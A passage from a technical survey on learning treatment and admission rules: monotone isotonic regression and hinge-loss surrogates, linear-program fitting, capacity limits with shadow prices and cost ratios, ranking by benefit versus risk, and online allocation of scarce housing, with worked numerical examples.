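The fitted probabilities are 0.486, 0.486 and 0.80. A cut-off at 0.5 accepts only applicants with two loans, which is the second-best rule. Exponential loss and logistic loss now give the same decisions as this cut-off. The scores under exponential loss are about −0.03, −0.03 and 0.69.

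This is a general property of isotonic regression. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove that for yes-or-no labels and a single ordered input, the pool-adjacent-violators fit minimises every loss in a large family at once, including squared loss, logistic loss and the loss from wrong decisions at any chosen threshold. Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, extend this to numerical outcomes and to partial orders, and so to several monotone inputs. Their proof shows that thresholding the fitted function at any level gives the best monotone acceptance set for the matching trade-off between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting.

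A lender can therefore fit the model once and change the cut-off later. It should cut at 0.75 if a bad loan costs three times as much as a missed good one, and at 0.4 if a missed good loan costs one and a half times as much as a bad one. With the fitted chances above, the first cut-off accepts applicants with two loans and the second accepts everyone. Each is the best monotone choice for its costs. Hinge loss doesn't allow this, because its ideal scores show only whether an applicant's chance of repaying is above or below one half. An organisation that expects its cut-off to change, for example because the number of places varies each year, has a good reason to prefer isotonic regression.

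The guarantee depends on allowing all monotone functions. Jordan and colleagues warn that with a parametric model, one with a fixed form and a few adjustable numbers, the best fit generally changes with the loss, even if every function in the model is increasing. The guarantee also fails for scores that rise and then fall if the turning point is estimated from the data. This is a reason to fix the healthy range of an input like blood sodium in advance.

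When a rule sorts people into three or more ordered grades, the number of wrong grades is the wrong loss to minimize, because doing so can give a stronger applicant a lower grade than a weaker one. *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints* (Kotłowski and Słowiński, 2012) gives an example with two applicants, one at least as good as the other on every input. The stronger applicant's chances of belonging in grades 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the weaker applicant's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The stronger applicant is more likely to deserve at least grade 2 and equally likely to deserve grade 3. Yet choosing the most probable grade, which minimizes the expected number of errors, gives the stronger applicant a 2 and the weaker one a 3. A penalty proportional to the distance between the predicted and true grades removes this reversal, and the penalty can be larger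 for grading too high than for grading too low.

### When a narrower class of scores is safe

Organisations often want something simpler than an arbitrary monotone function. Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions under which minimising hinge loss over a smaller class still finds the second-best rule:

- **A1.** Cutting any score in the class at any level above −1 and up to 1 gives an allowed acceptance set.
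- **A2.** For every allowed acceptance set, the class contains the score that equals 1 inside the set and −1 outside it.

The proof uses an identity. For a score f between −1 and 1,

average hinge loss of f = ∫ (error rate when cutting f at t) dt, for t from −1 to 1.

Under A1, every cut gives an allowed set, so every error rate in the integral is at least the second-best rate, R*. The interval has length 2, so the hinge loss is at least 2R*. Under A2, the class contains the two-valued score for the second-best set. All its cuts give that set, so its loss is exactly 2R*. Any other score that reaches this minimum must also have an error rate of R* at nearly every cut, and a continuity argument extends this to the cut at zero. For the lender, the scores −1, −1 and 1 have an average hinge loss of 0.80, twice the error rate of 0.40.

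The class of all non-decreasing scores between −1 and 1 meets both conditions. Increasing linear scores meet A1 but fail A2, because a straight line cannot jump from −1 to 1. In the lender's example, the middle score of a linear function is the average of the other two, and the average hinge loss simplifies to 1 − 0.16·f(1). Minimizing this loss sets f(1) to its limit of 1, so every score is 1 and everyone is accepted. The linear scores −0.75, −0.25 and 0.25 give a better rule, which accepts only applicants with two loans, but their hinge loss is 1.04, compared with 0.84 for accepting everyone.

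Changing the loss doesn't help the linear model. A logistic regression constrained to a non-negative slope gives every applicant in this example the same chance of repaying, 0.58, so no cut-off can separate the applicants with two loans from the rest.

Additive models also fail A2 when there are two or more inputs. Suppose a college wants to accept only applicants with both high grades and a high test score. The required scores are 1 for those applicants and −1 for the other three combinations, but adding a curve for grades to a curve for test scores cannot produce that pattern. Flexible trees and fine lattices can come much closer. To check a narrow model, the designer can compare its error rate on new data with that of an isotonic fit to the same few constrained inputs. A much lower error rate for the isotonic fit suggests that the narrow model's form or loss is causing avoidable errors.

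### The linear program

If scores must stay between −1 and 1, hinge loss is just 1 − Y·f(x). Minimising it over all monotone scores then becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For n records with scores f₁, …, fₙ, the program is to maximise

Σ ωᵢYᵢfᵢ

subject to fᵢ ≥ fⱼ whenever record i ranks at or above record j, and −1 ≤ fᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

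The weight ωᵢ sets how much an error on record i counts, and equals 1 if all errors matter equally. Standard software solves linear programs like this one far faster than the mixed-integer programs that economists had used for similar problems. Kotłowski and Słowiński had already used a linear program for monotone classification in 2012. They also showed that, for a large class of losses, minimising errors directly this way gives the same result as fitting isotonic regression and then applying a cut-off.

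The solution provides scores only for feature values in the data, and these scores can be extended to other values in more than one monotone way. A generous rule accepts a new applicant unless the program refused a past applicant who ranks at or above them. A strict rule accepts a new applicant only if the program accepted a past applicant who ranks at or below them. Both rules make the same decisions as the program on past records, but the generous rule will usually accept more new applicants, so the designer should choose between them before estimating how many places the rule will fill.

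Stopping the solver slightly early can be disastrous. Kitagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally common values, 1 and 2, where everyone at 1 has a positive label and everyone at 2 a negative one. A monotone rule can't accept the first group and refuse the second, so the best it can do is accept everyone or nobody, with an error rate of one half. The average hinge loss is

1 + (f(2) − f(1))/2,

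and any two equal scores minimise it. Now take the scores −0.001 and 0.001. The loss is 1.001, almost the minimum, but the rule refuses everyone at 1 and accepts everyone at 2, so every decision is wrong.

After solving the program, the designer can repair the rule by trying each distinct score as a cut-off and keeping the one with the lowest error rate. This works because, by the identity from the previous proof, the hinge loss is the error rate added up over cut-offs from −1 to 1, so at least one of those cut-offs has an error rate no higher than half the loss. In the example, a cut-off at 0.5 refuses everyone and brings the error rate back to one half.

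### How much data a monotone rule needs

Even an exact solution fits only the sample. Kitagawa and colleagues bound how much the fitted rule's expected error rate can exceed that of the best monotone rule in the population. If the rule is monotone in all d inputs, and the inputs are continuous without extreme concentrations of people at particular values, the excess shrinks at least as fast as these rates.

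| Monotone inputs | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) log n | Somewhat more than 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |

Eric Mbakop and Max Tabord-Meehan had earlier obtained the same rates for monotone treatment rules without a surrogate, so the linear program's speed does not come with worse rates. These are worst-case rates, and a particular population may be much easier. They are still a good reason not to fit an unrestricted monotone function to ten inputs and a few thousand records. An additive model or a small ensemble of lattices will usually predict better there, although it is no longer guaranteed to find the second-best rule.

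### From choosing labels to choosing treatments

An agency that decides whom to train can apply these results to the weighted labels it gets from a randomised trial. Let Z be a person's outcome, let D be 1 if they got the treatment and −1 if they did not, and let q be the probability of the assignment they received. The average outcome under a rule is

W = E[(Z/q) · 1{D matches the rule}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q makes up for the people with the same features who got the other assignment.

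As before, the label is D if Z is positive and −D if it is negative, and the weight is ω = |Z|/q. A rule falls short of the best possible result by ω whenever it disagrees with the label, so

W = E[max(0, Z/q)] − E[ω · 1{the rule disagrees with the label}].

The first term is the same for every rule. Maximising welfare therefore means minimising the weighted error rate.

Suppose two thirds of a trial's participants get training and the outcome is earnings minus the cost of training. A trained person with an outcome of $12,000 has the label 1 and a weight of 12,000 / (2/3) = $18,000. An untrained person with the same outcome has the label −1 and a weight of 12,000 / (1/3) = $36,000. If training makes no difference, there are two such trained people for each such untrained person, and their signed weights, ωY, cancel out. In general, the average of ωY among people with features x is their benefit,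 τ(x). The linear program therefore maximises an estimate of the sum of each person's benefit multiplied by their score.

Weighting is equivalent to changing how common each kind of person is, so the results on hinge loss apply unchanged. Jordan and colleagues' theorem also applies, so fitting isotonic regression to the values of ωY and accepting everyone whose fitted value is at least zero gives the monotone rule with the highest estimated welfare in the sample. The agency can also use doubly robust weights, which combine the trial's assignment probabilities with a model of outcomes and are often less noisy.

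### A job-training trial

Kitagawa and colleagues applied the linear program to the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment that randomly gave two thirds of applicants access to training and job-search help for 18 months. The data cover 9,223 people. The outcome is each person's earnings over the 30 months after assignment, minus the average cost of the services, $774, for those given access.

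The rule could use years of education and earnings in the year before the trial. If it offered someone a place, it also had to offer one to everyone with no more education and no higher earnings. There was no limit on places. Kitagawa and colleagues fitted the rule to 6,917 people and evaluated it on the other 2,306.

| Rule | Share treated | Estimated gain per person over treating nobody | 95% confidence interval |
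|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $67 | −$1,425 to $1,559 |
| Monotone rule | 77.7% | $626 | −$618 to $1,869 |

The monotone rule's estimated gain is about nine times as large, but both intervals include zero and overlap almost entirely. The data are compatible with either rule being better, and with both being worse than no programme. Individual earnings vary by tens of thousands of dollars, so a difference of a few hundred is hard to detect. If the estimate stayed at $626, the evaluation sample would need to be about four times as large for the interval to exclude zero.

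The trial also provides little evidence about which loss to use, because Kitagawa and colleagues did not fit competing rules with exponential or logistic loss. The case for hinge loss is based on the proofs and constructed examples, so it is still unknown how often the choice of loss changes real decisions.

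## Turning a limit on places into a cut-off

The job-training rule could accept everyone with a positive estimated benefit because places were unlimited. With a limit, the agency has to refuse some people who would gain. If it knows the benefit τ(x) for each kind of person, the best rule is still a cut-off, but a higher one. Estimating benefits from data adds problems, including the risk of accepting more people than there are places, but the form of the rule is easiest to see without them.

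### Deriving the cut-off

The agency wants to maximise E[π(X)τ(X)], but the share it accepts, E[π(X)], can be at most κ. In the standard argument, each place filled carries a penalty λ ≥ 0.

1. A rule within capacity leaves κ − E[π] at zero or above, so adding λ(κ − E[π]) cannot lower its total:

   E[πτ] ≤ E[πτ] + λ(κ − E[π]) = E[π(τ − λ)] + λκ.

2. The right side no longer links one person's decision to another's. It is largest if the agency accepts everyone whose benefit is above λ and refuses everyone whose benefit is below it.

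3. No rule within capacity can therefore deliver more than E[max(0, τ − λ)] + λκ, whatever the price.

4. A cut-off rule reaches this ceiling if the term added in step 1 is zero, which means that either the rule fills every place or λ is zero. If the share of people with a positive benefit is below κ, set λ to zero and leave some places empty. Otherwise, raise λ until the people above it no longer exceed the places.

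The cut-off λ is the larger of zero and the (1 − κ) quantile of benefit, the value that separates the top κ of the population from the rest. If several people have a benefit of exactly λ and there isn't room for all of them, a lottery fills the remaining places. Each of them gets in with probability

(κ − P(τ > λ)) / P(τ = λ).

In the running example, 1,000 people apply for 500 places, and the benefits at need levels 1 to 4 are 2, 5, 3 and 6. Without a monotonicity requirement, the agency accepts levels 4 and 2, for a total benefit of 250 × 6 + 250 × 5 = 2,750. Any benefit cut-off between 3 and 5 gives this result.

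### What one more place is worth

The price λ is also the benefit that one more place would add (the shadow price of capacity), because that place would go to someone at the cut-off.

| Places | Cut-off | Who gets in | Total benefit | Value of the next place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 40% of level 4, by lottery | 600 | 6 |
| 400 | 5 | Level 4 and 60% of level 2 | 2,250 | 5 |
| 500 | 3 to 5 | Levels 4 and 2 | 2,750 | 3 |
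| 600 | 3 | Levels 4 and 2 and 40% of level 3 | 3,050 | 3 |
| 1,200 | 0 | Everyone | 4,000 | 0 |

At exactly 500 places, the shadow price is a range from 3 to 5, because removing a place would reduce the benefit by 5 units and adding one would increase it by only 3. If the cost of a place equals the value of 4 units of benefit, the agency should keep 500 places.

Bhattacharya and Dupas also do the reverse calculation, estimating the smallest budget that achieves a given level of welfare. To reach a total benefit of 2,000, the agency in the example needs 350 places: 250 for level 4 and 100 for level 2.

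### When people differ in cost

If the limit is a budget and accepting someone costs c(x), the same four steps lead to accepting people when τ(x) − λc(x) is above zero. Dividing by the cost gives

τ(x) / c(x) > λ.

The agency ranks people by benefit per unit of cost and accepts them in that order until the money runs out. The shadow price λ is now the benefit of one more unit of money.

*Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) proves this result and illustrates it with a hospital that has too few intensive-care beds. Admission raises a type A patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the patient stays for 20 days. A type B patient gains 5 points and stays for 5 days. With 100 beds, the hospital can admit 5 type A patients a day, which saves 0.5 lives a day, or 20 type B patients, which saves 1. Admitting type B patients first therefore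 saves more lives, even though ranking by benefit alone puts type A first.

The cost in this formula is the extra cost of accepting someone rather than refusing them. When costs vary among people with the same features, the agency should divide their average benefit by their average cost rather than average each person's ratio. Suppose everyone in one group gains 4, but half cost 1 to accept and half cost 9. The average of the ratios is about 2.2, while the ratio of the averages is 4/5 = 0.8. A second group, whose members all gain 4 at a cost of 4, has a ratio of 1 and should come first. With a budget of 20, the agency can expect a gain of 20 from the second group and 16 from the first.

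Ranking by a ratio also makes the budget easy to change later. Kalashnov and colleagues point out that a larger budget only adds people to the list, so an agency that receives more money during a campaign does not have to withdraw any offers.

### The knapsack problem

Choosing people under a budget is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Each person is an item, with their benefit as its value and their cost as its weight. George Dantzig showed in 1957 that if items can be cut into pieces, it is optimal to pack them in decreasing order of value per unit of weight. A lottery is equivalent to cutting an item, since a person with a 40% chance of a place uses 40% of their cost on average. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (2023) uses Dantzig's result for a single treatment with unequal costs.

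An agency that has to accept or refuse each person outright can do badly by ranking applicants by gain per unit of cost. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and three applicants. Ana would gain 9 at a cost of 6, and Ben and Cara would each gain 7 at a cost of 5. Ana ranks first, with a ratio of 1.5 against 1.4, but accepting her leaves too little money for anyone else. The total gain is then 9, whereas accepting Ben and Cara would give 14.

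This problem matters less as programmes grow, because it affects only the last few people on the list. Cerulli proves that allowing people to be split adds at most twice the largest individual benefit to the total, however many people apply. In simulations with very uneven costs, splitting added an average of about 2% of the total benefit with 50 applicants and less than 0.1% with 500.

### When the programme must also reach a minimum number

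A funder may require a programme to serve at least a share ρ of the population, and this can make ranking by ratio wrong even for a large programme. The requirement adds a second price, ν, which is zero if the programme would serve enough people anyway. Cerulli shows that the agency should then accept people when

τ(x) − λc(x) + ν ≥ 0,

with a lottery among people exactly on the line if there are too many of them. Each acceptance earns the same bonus, ν, because it counts towards the minimum. The bonus matters most for cheap applicants, because it is large compared with their cost.

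Suppose a programme has a budget of 400 and three groups of 100 applicants.

| Group | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Light | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only a budget, the programme accepts the whole intensive group, for a total benefit of 1,200. Suppose it must also serve at least 130 people. If it kept to the ranking, it would replace some of the intensive group with people from the standard group, giving 70 intensive and 60 standard places and a total benefit of 1,080. But 90 intensive and 40 light places also cost 400 and serve 130 people, for a total benefit of 1,120. The best solution skips the standard group, although its ratio is twice that of the light group.

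The prices here are λ = 11/3 and ν = 8/3. With 3 more units of money, the programme could replace one light place with an intensive one and gain 11. If it had to serve 3 more people on the same budget, it would replace one intensive place with four light ones and lose 8. If the minimum number of people served is high enough, the rule can even accept people whom the programme slightly harms. A funder should prevent this by separately requiring that everyone accepted has a positive benefit.

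Ranking by ratio remains correct when costs are equal or when the minimum has no effect. In Cerulli's simulations with 500 applicants, it gave 15.2% of applicants a different decision from the optimal rule when costs varied and the minimum was binding. The figure was 0.1% when the minimum was too low to matter and 0.2% when costs were equal. These percentages do not measure how much benefit the ranking lost.

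Cerulli's alternative is almost as simple as ranking:

1. Check that the budget covers the required number of the cheapest applicants. If it doesn't, no solution exists.
2. Guess λ and score everyone by τ − λc.
3. Accept the required number of people with the highest scores.
4. Add others in order of score while their scores are positive and the money lasts.
5. Raise λ if the list costs too much, lower it if too much money is left over, and repeat.

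With 500 simulated applicants, this procedure delivered on average about 99.4% of the best possible total.

### Ranking by risk instead of benefit

A common mistake is to apply the cut-off to risk, which is easier than benefit to predict from old records. In the running example, filling the 500 places by need would accept levels 4 and 3 and deliver a total benefit of 2,250, which is 500 less than ranking by benefit would deliver.

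*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two approaches using an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York. The college randomly chose which students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid by a deadline. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who renewed in time from 37% to 43%. Among rules for reminding only some students, choosing those least likely to renew did very poorly. Choosing those most likely to renew worked well, and the best rule started with students in the middle and left the least likely until last. Reminding half the students by that rule achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with the 50% expected from a random half.

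One explanation is that a reminder works on people who are already close to acting. Suppose it multiplies every student's odds of renewing by 1.3. A 50% chance of renewing then rises to about 56.5%, but a 5% chance rises only to 6.4%, and a 95% chance only to 96.1%. Athey and colleagues found that a simple model of this kind, built on each student's predicted chance of renewing, was better for choosing students than a flexible model that estimated benefits directly. Predicted risk can therefore help estimate benefit even when ranking students by risk is a bad way to choose them.

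Sharma and Wilder compared ranking people by estimated benefit with ranking them by risk in five trials. When they used only the features available, ranking by benefit clearly did better in just one trial, the class-size experiment. When they imitated a much better model by also using outcomes that no agency could know in advance, ranking by benefit did better in all five. Where ranking by benefit worked, risk usually became the better choice only if a policymaker valued gains to a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as gains to a person at the 25th.

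Choosing people by risk or by benefit can also mean treating nearly the same number while selecting different people. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, modelled the use of cholesterol-lowering drugs in China. To prevent about 2.2 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years, doctors would have to treat 50.3 million people chosen by risk or 49.2 million chosen by benefit. Of the people chosen by either rule, 68.9% were chosen by both. Preventing one event required treating 33 people among those chosen only by risk, compared with 26 among those chosen only by benefit. The totals were close partly because the model calculated benefit from risk and cholesterol, so people at higher risk tended to have a higher calculated benefit.

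*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), a review, reports a much larger difference from a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. The treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points in patients selected by estimated benefit and by 1.65 points in patients selected by high blood pressure. But the first group contained everyone with a positive estimated benefit and the second everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130, so the comparison did not hold the number of patients fixed. A clinic with 500 places therefore cannot use it to work out how much it would gain by changing how it ranks patients.

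When an organisation can only offer help and people decide whether to take it, the relevant benefit is that of the offer. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) shows that the offer's benefit equals its effect on take-up multiplied by the effect of the help itself, provided that the offer works only through take-up and that the data include whatever influences both take-up and results. If an offer makes one person 10 percentage points more likely to accept help worth 30, the offer is worth 3. If it makes another person 50 points more likely to accept help worth 8, it is worth 4, so the second person ranks higher.

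### Accuracy near the cut-off

An error in an estimated benefit does no harm unless it moves someone across the cut-off. If the learned rule fills as many places as the best rule, the benefit it loses is

E[|τ(X) − λ| · 1{the two rules disagree}].

Each wrong decision loses benefit equal to the distance between the person's true benefit and the cut-off. The loss is larger for people far from the cut-off, but only a large error can change the decision about them. Close to the cut-off, ordinary errors are enough to change decisions.

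A model with a smaller average error can therefore produce a worse rule. Suppose one model estimates the benefits in the running example as 2, 5, 3 and 12. Its estimate for level 4 is twice the true benefit, which gives a mean squared error of 9, but the resulting rule still picks levels 4 and 2. Another model estimates 2, 3.9, 4.1 and 6. Its mean squared error is only about 0.6, but it ranks level 3 above level 2, and the resulting rule loses 500 units of benefit. If the agency had 250 places, neither error would reduce the benefit.

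Evaluation should focus on the number of places the organisation has, k. For a prediction task, a suitable measure is precision among the top k, which is the share of the k highest-scoring people who were in fact qualified. This measure ignores the order within the top k, which is reasonable because all of them get in.

Benefits have no such labels, so the agency needs a trial with participants whose data it did not use to build the ranking. For any cut-off, it takes the participants who score above it and compares the average outcomes of those who got the treatment and those who did not. Multiplying the difference by the number of people above the cut-off estimates the total gain. A Qini curve plots this total against the number treated or, in Kalashnov and colleagues' version, against the cost. In the running example, the curves for three rankings pass through these points:

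| Places | By benefit | By need | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2,750 | 2,250 | 2,000 |
| 750 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

An agency with 250 or 750 places would lose nothing by ranking people by need, but one with 500 places would lose 500 units. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) recommends comparing rules at the same capacity, which prevents a rule from looking better only because it treats more people.

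Rank-weighted average treatment effects, which Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues proposed in 2021, summarise a whole ranking in one number. For each share of the population, the method calculates how much the average benefit among the top-ranked people exceeds the average for everyone, then takes a weighted average of these differences. The result helps test whether a ranking contains any information about benefit. For choosing between two rankings when capacity is fixed, the height of the Qini curve at that capacity is more relevant, because the single number also reflects capacities the agency will never have.

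### Fixed cut-offs and batch ranking

To apply the rule, an organisation can either set a cut-off in advance and accept everyone above it, or wait until a batch of applications is complete and accept the highest-ranked people until the places run out. A fixed cut-off gives applicants an immediate answer that doesn't depend on who else applies, but the number accepted varies. Batch ranking fills the places exactly, but the effective cut-off changes from batch to batch.

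Suppose there are two batches of 100 applicants, and each batch has 50 places. In the first, 70 people would gain 5 and 30 would gain 3. In the second, 30 would gain 5 and 70 would gain 3.

| | Accepted in first batch | Accepted in second batch | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 4 | 70 | 30 | 500 |
| Ranking each batch | 50 | 50 | 460 |

Batch ranking refuses 20 people who would gain 5 and later accepts 20 who would gain 3. If the organisation can move places between batches, as it often can with money, the fixed cut-off is better. If the places are beds or classroom seats, the fixed cut-off accepts too many people from the first batch and leaves 20 places empty in the second. The organisation can combine the two methods by using a waiting list. It sets the fixed cut-off a little high, then fills any remaining places from the list in order of rank.

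When people cost different amounts, ranking them controls spending only if the organisation learns quickly what each person costs. Kalashnov and colleagues describe a campaign that treats people in rank order, keeps a running total and stops when the budget is nearly spent. If refusing someone costs nothing, the campaign can keep the gap between its spending and the budget to no more than the most one person could cost. If the bills arrive months later, the organisation has to set the cut-off using earlier data, and spending will match the budget only on average.

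Filling the places exactly does not guarantee how many of the people accepted are qualified. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, studied how employers and others can find the shortest list that contains a given number of qualified candidates on average. Suppose an employer wants 10 qualified candidates from a pool of 100. If every candidate in the pool is qualified, a list of 10 is enough. If each has only a 10% chance of being qualified, the list must include all 100. A score can be correct on average across both kinds of candidate and still give them all the same number. The employer then can't tell which pool it has, and any list length it chooses will be at least 45 people too long or too short for one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore guarantee the number of qualified candidates on average over many pools,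 which a cut-off based on past data can achieve.

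## Training a rule that stays within capacity

A cut-off at the shadow price is the best rule if the agency knows everyone's benefit and exactly who will apply. With only a sample, it has to learn the scores and control the number of acceptances at the same time. It can apply the capacity limit after training or build it into training. Applying it afterwards is easier and often good enough, but training without the limit doesn't prioritize accuracy near the cut-off, where errors change decisions.

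### Fitting the scores first

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on past cases, ignoring capacity.
2. Score a separate set of recent applicants.
3. Set the cut-off so that the share of them above it equals κ.

With 5,000 recent applicants and room for 20% of them, the cut-off is the 1,000th highest score. Step 2 uses only features, so the agency can use last month's applicants without waiting for their outcomes. The agency should not reuse the training records, because an overfitted model usually gives them more extreme scores than it gives new records.

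The cut-off also has sampling error. When it is estimated from 5,000 records, the true share above it typically differs from 20% by about 0.6 percentage points, or 6 people in a batch of 1,000. With 500 records, the difference is about 18 people.

Small errors in the scores can also determine who is selected. Sunada and Izumi applied this kind of rule to a school voucher programme, using data on 3,541 young people. They estimated each person's benefit from age and sex, then assigned vouchers from the highest estimate down until none were left. All girls aged 10 to 12 got one, but the vouchers ran out partway through the boys aged 12. A slight difference in estimated benefit between the sexes had put every 12-year-old girl ahead of every 12-year-old boy.

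When there is only one kind of place to allocate and the model is flexible, it is usually sensible to fit the model first and then set the cut-off. A simpler model, such as a linear score, has to compromise, and may fit the 80% of people who will be refused but rank the rest less accurately. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) points out that including the acceptance rate in training can give a better classifier at that rate than adjusting the cut-off afterwards.

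### Putting the acceptance rate into training

In *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) give the example of a company that can afford to send a printed catalogue to only 10% of its customers. Their method minimises classification errors while keeping the acceptance rate at or below such a limit.

The difficulty is that the acceptance rate gives training no direction. Suppose four people have scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, and the rule accepts scores above zero. The rate is 50%. Raising every score by 0.05 leaves it at 50%, so the slope is zero, and it stays zero until someone crosses the cut-off and the rate jumps. Goh and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp:

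σ(z) = max(0, min(1, ½ + z)).

The four people now count as 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of an acceptance, for a smoothed rate of 45%. Raising every score by 0.05 increases it to 50%, so training can use the change. The smoothed rate is also the expected acceptance rate of a rule that accepts each person with probability σ(z).

A multiplier v then puts a price on acceptances. In its simplest form, training alternates between two updates:

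1. Adjust the model to reduce the loss plus v times the smoothed rate.
2. Change v to max(0, v + s(rate − κ)), where s is a step size.

If the model accepts 16% when the limit is 10%, and the step size s is 5, the multiplier rises by 0.3. Each acceptance then adds more to the training loss, so the model accepts fewer people after the next update. If the acceptance rate falls below the limit, the multiplier falls too. The multiplier is a shadow price measured in training loss instead of benefit.

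Goh and colleagues use a more careful version for linear scores. They replace the ramp with a convex function that lies above it and touches it at the current scores. For a fixed multiplier, the problem becomes a support vector machine with weighted records, which standard software can solve. An outer search finds the multiplier, and the procedure repeats from the new scores. No round can make the solution worse, but the final result depends on the starting point.

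The capacity limit can apply to a different group of people from the one that supplies the labels. A bank knows repayment outcomes only for past borrowers, but it can count how many of its current applicants a rule would accept. It can therefore train the rule on the borrowers while limiting the acceptance rate among the applicants.

The smoothed rate can mislead if the organisation later uses an ordinary cut-off. If everyone scores 0.05, the smoothed rate is 55%, but a cut-off at zero accepts everybody. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* uses the smoothed rate to adjust the model and the real rate to adjust the multiplier, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as the real rule accepts too many people.

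Training of this kind may never settle on one model. Suppose the limit is 10% and only two models are worth considering:

| Model | Acceptance rate | Error rate | Error rate + 0.5 × acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| B | 14% | 16% | 23% |

At a penalty weight of 0.5, models A and B tie. If the weight is slightly higher, training selects A, which accepts fewer applicants than the limit allows, so the weight falls. Training then switches to B, which accepts too many, and the weight rises again. Using each model for a random half of the applicants gives an acceptance rate of exactly 10% and an error rate of 18%. In general, a mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so two are enough for a single capacity limit.

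Organisations may find a mixture hard to defend, since it can randomly assign two identical applicants to different models and give them different answers. Keeping only one model avoids this but loses the guarantee. If capacity is the only constraint, the designer can keep the better model and reset its cut-off using recent applicants.

### Building a lottery into the objective

Rules that people can read, such as an income ceiling, often cannot fill the places exactly. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore assume that if too many people are eligible, a lottery decides who gets a place. If G is the set of eligible people, P(G) their share of the population and W(G) the total gain from accepting them all, per member of the population, the gain with the lottery is

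W_c(G) = κ / max(κ, P(G)) · W(G).

The fraction is 1 if there are places for everyone eligible, and one half if twice as many people are eligible as there are places. W has to be the gain over accepting nobody, because otherwise the formula would also shrink outcomes people would have had anyway.

Suppose a programme has 1,000 applicants and 500 places, and can set its income ceiling at $20,000 or $30,000. The lower ceiling makes 400 people eligible, with an average benefit of 5, for a total of 2,000. The higher one makes 700 eligible, with an average benefit of 4.5. Accepting all 700 would give 3,150, but allocating the 500 places by lottery reduces the expected total to 3,150 × 500/700 = 2,250. The higher ceiling is better even though 200 eligible people miss out, because the lower one leaves 100 places empty.

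The lottery keeps the programme within capacity if staff hold it after applications close, but it loses some of the possible benefit. In the example, accepting everyone below $20,000 first and drawing lots only among the other 300 would give about 2,383. Sun raises a similar objection to lotteries in programmes where costs differ between people, because a lottery ignores those differences.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (Ye, 2026) estimates how uncertain the choice of rule is by giving every record a random weight, finding the best rule for the reweighted data, and repeating this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the best rule and its welfare could differ from the first estimate. An agency can also recalculate the eligible share for each set of weights to see how often a proposed rule would be oversubscribed.

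Ye recommends the rule with the highest average welfare across the possible populations. Ordinary welfare maximisation is the limiting case where prior information has no weight. Ye proves that the welfare lost through limited data shrinks at the best possible worst-case rate as the sample grows, and extends the result to settings with capacity limits. In the job-training trial and the Kenyan bed-net experiment, the method strongly favoured decision trees over linear rules.

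### Prices and queues when people arrive one at a time

A housing agency cannot wait for a complete batch of applicants while homes stand empty. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, studied Los Angeles County, which has more than 75,000 homeless people and about 28,600 permanent housing units, many of them already occupied. The vulnerability questionnaire used there sends people who score 8 or more towards the most intensive housing, however many such homes are available. Tang and colleagues propose this procedure instead:

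1. Use past records to estimate each person's chance of leaving homelessness with each kind of help.
2. Solve one linear program on those records to find a price for each scarce kind of help.
3. When someone arrives, subtract each price from the corresponding estimate and put the person in the queue with the highest result.
4. When a home becomes free, give it to the first person in its queue.

Suppose the prices are 0.25 for permanent housing, 0.10 for a short-term rent subsidy and zero for basic services.

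| | Permanent housing | Rent subsidy | Services | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of success | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| After subtracting the price | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0.40 | Permanent housing |
| Ben's chance of success | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | |
| After subtracting the price | 0.45 | **0.55** | 0.50 | Rent subsidy |

Ana and Ben would both do best in permanent housing, but Ana would lose more by getting a subsidy instead. If there is one home and one subsidy, giving Ana the home produces 1.45 expected successes, compared with 1.30 if Ben gets it. *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (Tanaka, 2026) shows that in problems such as allocating coupons, always choosing the best item for each person can fail when supplies are limited. Tanaka's method likewise favours giving each person items they would gain more from than others would.

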